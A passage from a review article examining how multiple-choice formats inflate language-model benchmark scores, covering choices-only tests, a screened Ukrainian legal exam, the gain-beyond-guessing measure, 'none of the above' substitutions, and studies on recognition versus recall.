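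An attempt to repair HellaSwag failed in a similar way. Chizhov and colleagues, whose work Chandak and colleagues discuss, found that prompted models could score up to 70% on HellaSwag without the question. They then selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which prompted models scored lower when given only the choices. The trained classifier still reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on the full benchmark. The selection made the test harder for prompted models but didn't remove the clues that a classifier could learn.

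### Screening a legal exam with one model

An evaluator could also run the choices-only test on each item and discard the items that a model can answer from the options alone. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Volodymyr Ovcharov tried this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine publishes for its exam for appellate judge candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, saw each item's options without the question eight times, in random orders. It chose the correct answer in 38.3% of attempts. It was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while random guessing would be expected to achieve this on fewer than one.

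Ovcharov removed the items that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times, which left 8,128. On these, Haiku scored 20.4% without the question. This is below chance because the filter had removed many items where the option Haiku tended to choose was correct and kept those where it was wrong.

The filter did not work for stronger models, which could use clues that Haiku had missed. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the screening, picked the correct answer in 51.5% of the remaining items without seeing the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%, GPT-5.4 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.0%. The items Haiku rejected did have a real problem, since eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of them. Ovcharov recommends screening with several models from different companies, but did not test whether this would work.

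Some of these scores could come from position bias, because the published order put the key at A in 29% of the remaining items. To estimate what a model would earn from its preferences alone, Ovcharov multiplied the share of its answers at each letter by the share of keys there and added the products:

habit score = Σ (answers at letter *i*) × (keys at letter *i*)

Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question, barely above its habit score of 28.7%. It chose A on 92% of items, and the options gave it almost no information about the answers. GPT-5.6 scored 26.5 points above its habit score of 25.0%. Of the eighteen models that had no part in the screening, the four strong ones beat their habit scores by 8 to 27 points, and the other fourteen by at most about 3 points.

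A second control doesn't require an estimate of the habit. Ovcharov took 400 of the remaining items and placed the key in each of the four positions in turn. Suppose a model ignores what the options say and picks the first position 50% of the time, the second 30%, and the third and fourth 10% each. Its accuracy with the key in each position will match these percentages, which add up to 100%, so its average accuracy will be 25% however strong the preference. Apart from sampling error, an average above 25% therefore means that the model is responding to the content of the options.

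Sonnet 4.6 had a strong position bias in this experiment, scoring 12.2% when the correct option came first and 65.0% when it came last. Its accuracy across the four positions still averaged 35.7%, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 showed almost no position preference and averaged 50.2%. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 27.1%, which is within sampling error of chance.

Simple clues don't explain the leak. Always choosing the option with the most words would score 30.1% on the full exam, and searching for the options' opening words in 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation would find the key 12.8% of the time. The questions and keys had been public since July 2024, so the strong models might have memorized them. When asked to supply a hidden distractor, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. But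 the models were no more likely to find the key on these items than on others. Ovcharov found no evidence that memorization explained the scores, although only a test of a strong model trained before the exam's publication could rule it out.

The more likely explanation is that the options make sense by themselves. One item asks which acts a child under 14 may perform independently. The correct answer is "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "various everyday transactions". A reader who knows that Ukraine's civil code uses the first phrase can pick it without seeing the question.

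The four-option items in LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exam questions, give no such opportunity because their options refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii", and mean nothing without them. Ovcharov ran the choices-only test on all 1,655 of these items. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 both scored 22.8%, close to chance. With the question included, they scored 64.2% and 80.8%.

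Ovcharov also tried to repair the Ukrainian items by replacing their distractors with correct answers to other questions. Every option was now a true statement of law, and Sonnet 4.6's choices-only accuracy fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. But a score so far below chance shows that the options still carried information about the key. The replacement distractors resembled each other and left the key as the odd one out, so Sonnet tended to avoid it. Anyone who knew this could do better than chance by ruling out the option Sonnet preferred.

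### Whether success without the question implies a lack of understanding

Chandak and colleagues argue that any choices-only accuracy above chance casts doubt on how well a benchmark measures the ability to answer questions, because the model never sees the question. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) object in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* that finding the correct option without the question can still take knowledge. A student who doesn't know an answer may rule out false statements or work out what the examiner probably asked. Recognizing the wording of the civil code would be a similar case. Ovcharov didn't test people, so we don't know how well Ukrainian lawyers would do on the options alone.

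To study how models find the correct answer, Balepur and colleagues tested twelve models on 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. The models answered with and without the question, and with and without written reasoning. All of them scored well above chance on the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw only the options, and in at least 25 when they also saw the question. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason more raised its choices-only score just slightly.

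The result was similar on the legal exam. When Ovcharov told Sonnet 4.6 to reason step by step, its accuracy rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% with only the choices. The second increase could have been due to chance. If models found the correct option from the choices alone mainly by working through a problem, more reasoning should have raised choices-only accuracy by more.

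Balepur and colleagues then read 180 reasoning traces that three models wrote when shown only the options for ARC items. In some traces, the models relied on superficial clues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number in the list. More often, they recalled facts about the options, eliminated false statements, noticed what several options had in common or guessed the hidden question. One model, for example, rejected options because spiders eat insects, not grass. Superficial clues were more common in traces that led to a wrong answer, though a similar analysis of MMLU traces found no such relationship.

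Among ARC traces that guessed the hidden question, the guess matched the original in meaning in 83% of successful traces and 9% of unsuccessful ones. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. We would expect a large difference, because a model that guesses the right question will usually find the right answer. The percentages don't show how many successes depended on guessing the question. Models may also have seen some of the questions during training, although none of their guesses matched an original word for word.

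Other traces point to a fault in the item. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which releases heat. Its options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. Gemini then chose the glass bottle, because the other three heat or preserve things.

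They present this as a fix, since Gemini no longer found the key without the question. But Gemini was still using the odd-one-out rule, which now pointed to a distractor. If an evaluator changed every item this way, choices-only scores could fall below chance, as they did when Ovcharov replaced the distractors in the legal exam. It would be safer to make the odd one out as likely to be the key as any other option.

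This analysis depends on whether a written trace reflects how the model reached its answer. Balepur and colleagues ran three checks. First, the models usually kept the answer they had given without reasoning. Second, GPT-5 could identify the model's chosen option from the trace more than 90% of the time. A justification written after the model had already chosen its answer would pass both checks. Third, they altered the options of 42 items, for example by duplicating the key or making it false, and the models always either mentioned the change or switched their answer. This is better evidence, but the changes were conspicuous, and a model might mention a duplicated option while leaving out a subtler influence. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the traces as "soft evidence".

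Chandak and colleagues also trained DeBERTa-v3-large, an older model with about 500 million parameters, and it did about as well as Qwen3-4B on TruthfulQA v2, MMLU and HellaSwag. Such a small model probably relied more on patterns in the wording than on knowledge of the subjects. On the screened legal exam, only the strongest models could find many of the correct answers, which is consistent with their relying on knowledge. But Ovcharov prompted those models without training any of them on the exam, so a classifier trained on the legal items might find patterns there too.

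Even if the options contain a superficial clue, a model may not use it when it can read the question. When Balepur and colleagues examined traces for the same items with the question present, models usually mentioned superficial clues after solving the problem, as a check on the answer. On ARC and MMLU, models scored much higher with the question than without it. On SuperGPQA, the difference was small for some models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, when they answered without reasoning, so much of their score with the question present may have come from the options. Reasoning widened the difference.

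The legal results put rough limits on how much the options could have contributed. Nova Pro scored 58.0% on the screened items with the question. Without it, the model did no better than its habit of favoring certain answer positions would predict, so there is no sign that clues in the options inflated its score. GPT-5.6 scored 95.8% with the question and 51.5% without, so it needed the question for at least 44% of the items. For the rest, it could have used the question, the options or both, and a choices-only test can't show which. Giving the model the same question with and without its options measures their effect more directly. Raman and colleagues did this alongside their own choices-only condition.

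## Experiments that ask the same question with and without options

A model that can't write the correct answer to a question may still pick it from a list. Some of these successes are lucky guesses, but the options can also help in four other ways.

The model may eliminate options until one is left. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model was shown a photograph of a New Zealand actress and had to choose her birth date from seven options. It rejected three dates in June and July as "too close to the New Year" and eventually chose 5 July 1984, which was correct. Elimination can also rest on sound knowledge, as in the earlier example of picking iron because it is the only metal on the list.

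A model may also work backward from the options. To find the positive number *x* for which *x*³ + *x* = 30, it would normally have to solve a cubic equation. If the options are 2, 3, 4 and 5, it can just try each one and find that 3 works. In an earlier project, Raman and colleagues saw models plug in options this way on economics questions, which led them to compare the formats systematically.

A model can also use the options to correct a near miss. If it calculates 4.6 and the options are 1.2, 4.9, 9.8 and 49, it can choose 4.9 as the closest. This inflates the score if the model used the wrong formula, but if it only rounded an intermediate step differently from the test-maker, it avoids an unfair penalty.

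The options may also show what kind of answer the examiner expects. One art history question that Liu and colleagues examined reads "Goya created this work while". A year, an illness or a city could truthfully complete the sentence. Only the options, which include political exile, service as a soldier and work as a court painter, make clear that the question is about his position at the time. A model that gives a different answer without the options may know just as much about Goya.

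### A measure of the gain beyond guessing

A comparison of the two formats measures the combined effect of all this help, plus luck. Raman and colleagues remove the luck with the calculation introduced earlier. If A_MC is a model's multiple-choice accuracy, A_FT its accuracy on free answers and *k* the number of options, the gain beyond guessing is

E = A_MC − [A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/*k*]

Collecting the terms gives the form in which the measure is easiest to calculate:

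E = (A_MC − 1/*k*) − A_FT(*k* − 1)/*k*

Suppose a model scores 90% with four options and 60% without them. Blind guessing on the 40% it can't answer would add 10 points, for a predicted score of 70%. The gain is the other 20 points, which matches the result of the formula, (0.90 − 0.25) − 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.20.

Some papers instead subtract the free-answer score from the chance-corrected multiple-choice score. In this example, the corrected score is 0.867, so the difference is 0.267. E is always (*k* − 1)/*k* times that difference, or three-quarters of it with four options. The two figures describe the same result on different scales, so they have to be converted to the same scale before they are compared.

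The maximum possible E also falls as models improve. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly without options can't have an E above 0.30 with four options, because its multiple-choice score can't exceed 100%. At 90%, the limit is 0.075. A very accurate model can therefore have a small E even if it uses the options. E can understate how much the options help, because models sometimes fail to pick an answer they can write, and those losses cancel part of the gain.

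### Five ways of presenting a question

Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, using up to 5,000 questions from most of the datasets. Most of the models were open, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The experimenters removed the options from benchmarks that were originally multiple choice, including MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. For benchmarks that originally had free answers, mainly in mathematics, economics and predicting what a program will print, they used versions with options. Many of the wrong options in these versions were mistakes made by 60 open models.

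Each question could appear in five ways.

| Presentation | What the model sees first | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Free answer | The question | Reasons and writes an answer |
| Multiple choice | The question and its options | Reasons and picks an option |
| Multiple choice with "none of the above" | The question and its options, with "none of the above" in place of one | Reasons and picks an option |
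| Delayed options | The question | Reasons and writes an answer, then sees the options and picks one |
| Delayed options with "none of the above" | The question | Reasons and writes an answer, then sees the altered options and picks one |

The larger models gained the most from the options. In the first version of the paper, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 20 to 30 percentage points higher on multiple choice than on free answers, and the gap was wider for reasoning models. The October 2025 revision puts the gap for larger models at 30 to 40 points. Lucky guesses account for part of the gap. A model that scores 50% on free answers would be expected to score 62.5% with four options if it guessed at random on the questions it couldn't answer. If it scores 85% instead, E, its gain beyond guessing, is 22.5 points. Most of the open reasoning models still had a larger gain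 beyond guessing than any of the other models.

Small models often scored lower when given options than their free answers combined with blind guessing would predict, because the distractors misled them. A low multiple-choice score can therefore understate what a small model can work out, and a high score can overstate what a large model can.

In the choices-only condition, where models don't see the question, most models beat random guessing on benchmarks originally written as multiple choice, as in the experiments of the previous section. The benchmarks on which models scored below chance had usually started with free answers and had options added later. Distractors made from other models' mistakes may look more plausible to a model than the correct answer, at least when it can't see the question.

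### Reasoning before or after the options appear

The delayed presentation shows how much a model gains from seeing the options while it reasons. A model without a built-in reasoning mode first worked through the question and answered it. It then saw the options and had to name a letter immediately, with no chance to test each option. Raman and colleagues conclude that multiple choice remains a good proxy for free answers under these conditions, but not when a large model can reason with the options in view.

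Models did not always pick the option that matched the answer they had just written, so the experimenters counted an item as correct if either the written answer or the delayed choice was right. Even under this lenient rule, the three largest models without a reasoning mode scored higher when they saw the options from the start.

Reasoning models, by contrast, initially scored higher with delayed options than with ordinary multiple choice, but they had reasoned twice, once before the options appeared and once after. Raman and colleagues then switched off the second round of reasoning in the Qwen3 models, which allow this. These models now scored lower than they had on ordinary multiple choice, and the difference was larger than for the models without a reasoning mode.

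This is good evidence that models use the options while they reason, because the main change was when the options appeared. It doesn't show that all of the gain was undeserved. If a stem is ambiguous, a model that sees the options late may already have answered a different question and can't start again.

To see how often near misses explained the gap, Raman and colleagues looked at items that a model got right with the options and wrong without them. In reasoning models, choosing the option closest to the wrong free answer accounted for about 23% of these cases. Even that figure may overstate the role of near misses, because with four options, a wrong answer unrelated to the key would still fall closest to it about a quarter of the time. Most of the reasoning models' gains must therefore have come from something else, such as elimination, working backward or a clearer idea of the question.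 The figure was much higher for some models without a reasoning mode, reaching 59% for Gemma 3 27B and 86% for Gemma 3 12B.

Near misses also make wrong choices harder to interpret. A model may choose a distractor only because it is closest to a different wrong answer the model reached, not because the model made the mistake the distractor was designed to catch. In the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Raman and colleagues report that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its actual error. They also found that harder distractors do not reliably stop models from exploiting the options.

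Training may help explain why reasoning models rely so much on the list of options. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check, and multiple-choice questions are a convenient source. Liu and colleagues trained two small models that accept images, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 7B, on 5,000 such questions. On MMMU, a college-level benchmark with images, the 7B model's multiple-choice score rose from 51.6% to 56.4%, while its free-answer score fell from 21.4% to 17.1%. On MMLU-Pro, neither of the 7B model's scores changed by more than a point. For the 3B model, the gap between the formats grew on both benchmarks, mainly because the multiple-choice score rose.

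Rewarding a model for choosing the right letter reinforces a lucky guess as much as a correct solution. Guo, Ge and colleagues, in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, warn of the same problem but argue against simply removing the options, because models can also learn from the contrast between the correct option and distractors written by experts. This doesn't establish how the models in Raman and colleagues' experiment learned to use options, since their developers trained them on different data.

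### "None of the above" as a test of elimination

Evaluators can test whether a model finds answers by elimination by replacing the correct option with "none of the above". A model that looks for the least implausible option will probably pick a wrong one, whereas a model that solves the problem itself should choose "none of the above" because its answer isn't listed.

Raman and colleagues replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which they used instead of "none of the above" because the options were in random order. For questions with *k* options, they replaced the correct answer in one of every *k* questions and a random distractor in the others. With four options, a model that always chose the new option would therefore score 25%, the same as random guessing.

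A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" in 58% of the cases where it was the right answer and in 6% of those where it was wrong. So the model had no general bias toward the phrase, but it often picked a wrong answer when the correct one was missing from the options. Most reasoning models scored 10 to 20 points lower when they saw the options only after reasoning and "none of the above" was included than when they could reason over the full set of options.

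When the models saw only the options, the pattern reversed. Reasoning models chose "none of the above" about 56% of the time and the other models about 30%, although it was correct in only 25% of cases. Perhaps no option looks right without a question, so a cautious model rejects them all. Choices-only scores fell closer to chance when "none of the above" was in the list, but this doesn't prove that the new option removed the clues. A model that picks it by default will be right on about a quarter of those items, whatever clues the other options contain.

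Liu and colleagues used a harsher version of the test, replacing the correct option with "none of the above" in every question. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro in percent.

| Model | Original options | "None of the above" replaces the key | No options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.0 | 22.9 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.0 | 54.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 87.3 | 70.1 | 85.9 |

Elimination alone doesn't explain the drop, because these models did much worse than they did without options. Llama 3.3 70B could write the correct answer to 61.4% of the questions, yet it chose "none of the above" only 22.9% of the time when the correct answer wasn't listed. It must often have picked a distractor on questions it could answer without options.

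For example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B saw a picture of a forest and had to choose between a shopping mall, a street, a home and "none of the above". It correctly rejected the first three, then rejected "none of the above" because the picture showed a forest. It answered C, "home", which had replaced "forest" from the original item. Across the experiment, the share of responses in which the reasoning and the final choice disagreed rose from 18% to 50%. Liu and colleagues also found that models often kept the letter that had been correct before the change, which may mean they had memorized some of the test.

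Training may also make models less likely to reject the whole list. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025) gave models questions on arithmetic, specialist knowledge and medical decisions in which none of the options was valid. Models that had been through alignment training, which teaches them to follow instructions and be helpful, often picked an invalid option anyway. Among base models, which have not had this training, larger ones were better at refusing. A model that picks a wrong option when the correct one is missing may therefore be following the instruction to choose.

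The test can also overstate what a model knows. A model that recognizes three wrong options gets credit for "none of the above" without knowing the right answer. This may be why all four models that Liu and colleagues tested on MMMU scored higher with "none of the above" than with free answers. InternVL3-8B, for example, scored 53.9% with "none of the above" and 40.3% with free answers. On questions that ask for the best answer rather than the only correct one, the second-best option may become defensible once the key is removed. A lower score after the change shows that a model depends on the key being in the list, but it doesn't measure how often the model had answered by elimination.

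### Questions that need their options

The gap between the formats will look too large if the free-answer version includes questions that depend on their options. Raman and colleagues therefore removed MMLU-Pro questions that referred to the options, with phrases such as "which of the following", and those whose stems did not end in a period or question mark. This left 7,130 of the 12,032 questions, or 59%.

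A search for phrases misses question stems that are ambiguous for other reasons. Liu and colleagues used a language model to help judge whether 1,000 sampled MMLU-Pro questions still made sense without options, and only 48.9% passed. If they are right and their sample is representative, at least a sixth of the MMLU-Pro questions that Raman and colleagues kept still needed their options. A model could lose many points on such questions even if it had all the knowledge they test.

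Some questions pass the filters but can't be graded by a program. One law question asks whether a state court should look to federal or state law, and its options pair each answer with different reasons, so "state law" alone doesn't identify the correct option. Raman and colleagues left such items out of the free-answer tests. The remaining questions mostly have numerical or other short answers, so the results may not apply to subjects where good answers are longer.

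Raman and colleagues' rule for grading numbers could also widen the gap. It rounds the key to as many decimal places as the model gives and then requires an exact match. If the key is 4.87, a model that writes 4.9 gets credit, but one that writes 4.874 does not. They meant to penalize false precision, but test-makers often round their keys, and then 4.874 may be the more accurate answer. If the same model saw the options, it would choose 4.87 and get the point.

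Questions written for free answers avoid the problem of incomplete stems. Liu and colleagues took a set of such questions from SimpleQA and added five distractors to each. GPT-4.1 helped write the distractors, and people checked them. The last column of the table shows Raman and colleagues' measure for these results.

| Model | Free answer | Six options | Free answer plus blind guessing | E, in points |
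|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3% | 34% | 19.2% | 14.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 39% | 28.3% | 10.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44% | 68% | 53.3% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 77% | 57.5% | 19.5 |

These questions make sense without their options, so most of the gain probably comes from elimination or from recognizing a fact that the model couldn't recall. Elimination would be easy if the distractors were implausible. Models may also decline to answer an obscure question when it is open-ended but choose an answer when given options.

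The same calculation gives a different result for MMLU-Pro. On the questions that Liu and colleagues judged suitable for free answers, E is 5.7 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.2 for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5 mini, assuming every question has ten options. The ceiling on E doesn't explain these low values, since GPT-5 mini could have gained up to 12.7 points. For the two stronger models, blind guessing is enough to account for all or nearly all of the difference between the formats.

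The gap of 30 to 40 points that Raman and colleagues found is therefore not a general estimate of how much multiple choice inflates scores. The two studies used different models, benchmarks and grading methods, so we can't say exactly why their results differ. But the gap nearly disappears on carefully selected MMLU-Pro questions, which suggests that unclear stems and strict grading can produce much of it.

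### Calculations in environmental science

Ran, Ma and colleagues checked several of these explanations in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (August 2026). They used AtmosSci-Bench, an existing atmospheric science benchmark with 67 question templates. Each template appears with ten sets of numbers, giving 670 four-option questions. In one condition, models saw the options and named a letter. In the other, they had to write a short Python program to calculate the answer, and the experimenters ran the program and compared its output with the answer key.

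The table gives accuracy in percent and the gaps in percentage points. Ran and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash in both conditions. For the other three models, they used multiple-choice scores from the benchmark's creators, who had not reported separate scores for the questions with sound keys.

| Model | Multiple choice | Chance-corrected | Calculated, within 20% of the key | Gap | Gap without defective keys |
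|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 92.7 | 61.9 | 30.8 | 15.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5 | 84.7 | 55.7 | 29.0 | n/a |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1 | 84.1 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1 | 73.5 | 53.0 | 20.5 | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3 | 51.1 | 29.6 | 21.5 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.0 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 20.8 | n/a |

Ran and colleagues summarize the effect as a loss of 12 to 39 points of accuracy when a model has to calculate the answer instead of selecting it. Each gap is the difference between a chance-corrected score and a free-answer score. On the scale of E, the gaps without defective keys are about 9 to 20 points.

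Strict numerical grading explains little of this. The scores in the table already count any result within 20% of the answer key as correct, and tightening the limit to 5% lowered them by only 1.9 to 3.4 points. Most of the failed calculations were far from the correct value.

The models' responses show how the options turned some of these failures into correct answers. When a model's program gave a badly wrong number, the model often reached the same number in the multiple-choice version and then selected the nearest option. In the clearest cases, the model stated that its result wasn't among the options. Ran and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so these examples don't contradict Raman and colleagues' finding that near misses explain a minority of cases. Also, this tactic should work best on calculation questions with widely spaced options.

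Defective answer keys had a much larger effect. An audit with several language models flagged 19 of the 67 templates. Removing these templates raised accuracy by 6 to 18 points on the calculated answers but by only 2 to 6 on multiple choice, and about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's gap disappeared. A wrong key penalizes a model that calculates correctly, but a model given the options can still choose the one closest to its result.

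The published scores imply that Gemini picked the keyed option on about 89% of the 190 questions from the flagged templates, but that its calculations came within 20% of the key on only about 17%. Some of these questions may be ambiguous rather than wrongly keyed. On nine of the 19 templates, two models that solved the questions independently both contradicted the key. On the other ten, they disagreed with each other, which suggests that the stem allows more than one reading. Gemini could then use the options to infer which reading the test-maker intended.

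Writing a program adds a demand unrelated to atmospheric science. Ran and colleagues estimated its effect on a separate set of 436 problems, which models answered without options, either with a program or in prose. The two scores differed by at most about three points for the general-purpose models they tested both ways. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% with a program and 95.6% in prose. The programming requirement therefore can't explain the gaps of the stronger models. Ran and colleagues did not test Qwen2.5-72B in prose, and they advise reading the gaps of the weakest models as upper limits.

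The two conditions also grade questions with several parts differently. A program gets credit only if every quantity it returns is right, whereas a model that would have got one quantity wrong can still earn full credit by choosing the right letter. On those questions, part of the gap comes from stricter grading rather than from information in the options.

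## Answers that models recognise but do not produce

A table with four cells can show how many questions a model gets right in both formats, only with options, only without them, or in neither. Average scores for the two formats don't show this. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly with options and 40 without. One might get 40 right in both formats and 20 only with options. The other might get 20 right in both, 40 only with options and 20 only without.

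| Result | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both formats | 40 | 20 |
| Right only with options | 20 | 40 |
| Right only without options | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both formats | 40 | 20 |

The averages fix only the difference between the two middle rows:

right only with options − right only without = A_MC − A_FT

That difference is 20 for both models. But the second model got 20 questions wrong with options that it answered correctly without them, while the first model had no such questions.

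Blind guessing among four options on the 60 questions that the first model failed would account for about 15 of its 20 extra answers.

### Questions about long recordings

*LongAudioSpan* (Huang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) fills in the four cells for five commercial models that accept audio. The models answered 1,080 questions about recordings that lasted from ten minutes to more than two hours, once with four options and once without. Language models graded the open-ended answers against a list of criteria. An answer passed if it earned at least 80% of the credit and failed if it earned 20% or less. The researchers excluded the 39% of cases in between.

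| | Free answer passes | Free answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| Right with options | 21% | 19% |
| Wrong with options | 6% | 15% |

Free answers failed in 34% of all cases. In 19% of all cases, the free answer failed but the model picked the correct option when given a list. Random guessing would have produced 8.5%, a quarter of the 34%. However, GPT-5.4 picked the correct option 41% of the time from the questions and options alone, without the recordings. At that rate, a model that had heard nothing useful would reach 14%. Much of the 19% could therefore come from guessing the most plausible option, although GPT-5.4 wasn't one of the five models, and the questions they failed may have been harder than average.

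Some correct answers are difficult to explain by guessing. One question asks when the first customer testimonial begins in a ten-minute recording, and all five models chose the correct time, 08:12. Without options, they gave 04:55, 08:44, 01:14, 08:31 and 05:28. They can't have picked the option closest to their own estimate, because each estimate was closer to a wrong option than to 08:12. The options may have let them check a few moments in the recording instead of searching all of it.

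Questions about when something happens had the largest gap between formats. Their average free-answer score was 53% of their multiple-choice accuracy. Counting questions, by contrast, had low scores in both formats, so seeing four possible counts apparently did little to help a model that had miscounted.

In 6% of cases, models were right only without options. One of these questions asked for a summary. All five models answered it correctly without options, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options. A model can therefore get a multiple-choice question wrong even though it would give a user the right answer.

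Huang and colleagues also measured how well the multiple-choice result predicts the free-answer score, this time including partly correct answers. When a question that the models got right with options is paired with one that they got wrong, the first has the higher free-answer score 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A multiple-choice result with no predictive value would give 50%. Part of the mismatch comes from the grading, since the criteria for free answers also reward supporting details that a letter can't express.

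### Pruning a model that knew the answers

Another way to study the gap is to start with answers that a model can produce and then damage the model. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this by pruning, which sets some of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero to save memory and computation. They pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B using WANDA, which ranks weights by their size and by the strength of the signals they act on, and did not retrain the model afterward.

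The test had 200 questions in each of several languages. Each prompt included a passage containing the answer, so the task was closer to reading comprehension than to recall. For free answers, the model wrote the most probable token at every step. For multiple choice, the experimenters compared the probabilities of four option texts. They kept only the questions that the intact model had answered correctly in both formats, so pruning caused every later failure.

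After pruning, the model could still select the correct answer but no longer wrote it for 39% of these questions in Swahili, 35% in Arabic and 12% in English. Overall free-answer accuracy in English did not reflect most of these changes. It fell by only 1.1 points, presumably because the pruned model also got some questions right that the intact model had missed.

Many of the lost answers still ranked near the top. Wen and colleagues ranked all 151,936 tokens in the model's vocabulary by their probability at the start of the answer. When the model could still select the correct answer but not write it, the answer's first token had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed. A model that always writes the top-ranked token will miss any answer whose first token ranks lower, even if it ranks second or third.

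Sampling can select tokens that the model does not rank first. On 100 questions per language, pruning reduced the accuracy of the single most probable answer from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions for which at least one of ten sampled answers was right hardly changed, from 57.0% to 56.3%. Ten samples recovered 30% of the questions that the pruned model had failed. The figure was 59% in Swahili and 12% in Bengali. Bengali also had the highest share of answers that the model could select but not write, at 50%, so a model that recognises an answer is not always close to producing it.

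A list of options might help a model by showing what kind of answer to write. Wen and colleagues tested this by having a model write its answer after seeing different lists.

| Candidates in the prompt | Accuracy of the written answer |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Three distractors | 42.2% |
| Four unrelated answers | 32.1% |
| Three distractors and the key | 75.8% |

The candidate list helped only when it contained the key. Wen and colleagues don't state whether they used the pruned model here, and the accuracy without candidates matches the intact model's. Whichever model they used, the result doesn't show that it retained the answer, because the distractors were answers to other questions while the key came from the passage in the prompt. A model could often find the key by checking which option appeared in the passage. Using distractors that looked more like the key barely changed the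 multiple-choice results, but those distractors also came from other questions.

Some of the lost answers may also have been correct. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is less precise but consistent with the first. The grading program rejected it because it did not contain the text of the reference answer. Adding one solved example to the prompt to show the expected style reduced the accuracy lost to pruning from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic.

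Wen and colleagues found the same pattern in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini. But among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B versions clearly kept their multiple-choice accuracy while getting worse at open-ended questions. In the smaller versions, pruning harmed multiple-choice performance at least as much as open-ended performance. All these models are small, and removing half the weights without retraining is a severe form of compression. The experiment shows that a model can lose the ability to write an answer before it loses the ability to select it, but not how often this happens in large models or under milder compression.

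### Authors of little-cited papers

GPT-4o has a wide gap between recognising answers and producing them, without any pruning. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave it the titles and years of 9,108 research papers in *Dreaming Up Authors* and asked it to name the authors. They scored each free answer by dividing the number of correct names by the number of different names in the model's list and the true list combined. If a paper has three authors and the model gives two of them plus one wrong name, the score is 2/4, or 50%.

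In the multiple-choice version, GPT-4o was given the true author list and three wrong lists of the same length, made up of random names from the same field. In a harder version, each wrong list kept the first author and replaced one other author with one of the first author's real collaborators. For single-author papers, the wrong answers were three of that author's collaborators. The multiple-choice figures below are corrected for chance.

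| Citations | Free answer | Options with random names | Options with a real collaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.9% | 78.9% | 52.8% |
| 65–128 | 5.7% | 96.7% | 72.7% |
| 4,097 or more | 64.5% | 100% | 94.5% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the failures on rarely cited papers mainly reflect trouble retrieving the names, not a complete lack of knowledge. They draw on a 1972 theory of human memory in which recall takes two steps, finding a candidate and recognising it as correct. A recognition test supplies the candidate, so only the second step remains. On this theory, the gap should be widest for facts of intermediate strength, because very weak memories are too weak even for recognition, and very strong ones can be recalled without help. The gap is widest for papers with 65 to 256 citations, but it is still 78 points for the least cited papers, where recognition should be weak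 if the theory holds.

Clues in the options could explain some of this. The names of a real team may look more coherent than a random set, for instance because the members share a nationality. A title about Brazilian soils might also suggest Portuguese names.

The harder lists have a different weakness. Suppose the true authors are Adams, Baker, Cole and Diaz, and the three wrong lists replace Baker, Cole and Diaz respectively. Each wrong list contains a name that appears in no other list, so a model could find the true list without reading the title by choosing the one with no unique name. This rule works unless all three wrong lists replace the same author, as they must when a paper has only two authors. A choices-only test on these lists would show how much of the 52.8% could come from such clues.

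### The generative AI paradox

An earlier hypothesis is nearly the opposite. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) proposed that generative models, unlike people, can produce impressive work without a matching ability to understand such work. The results of their language and image experiments varied by task, but they considered the overall support robust.

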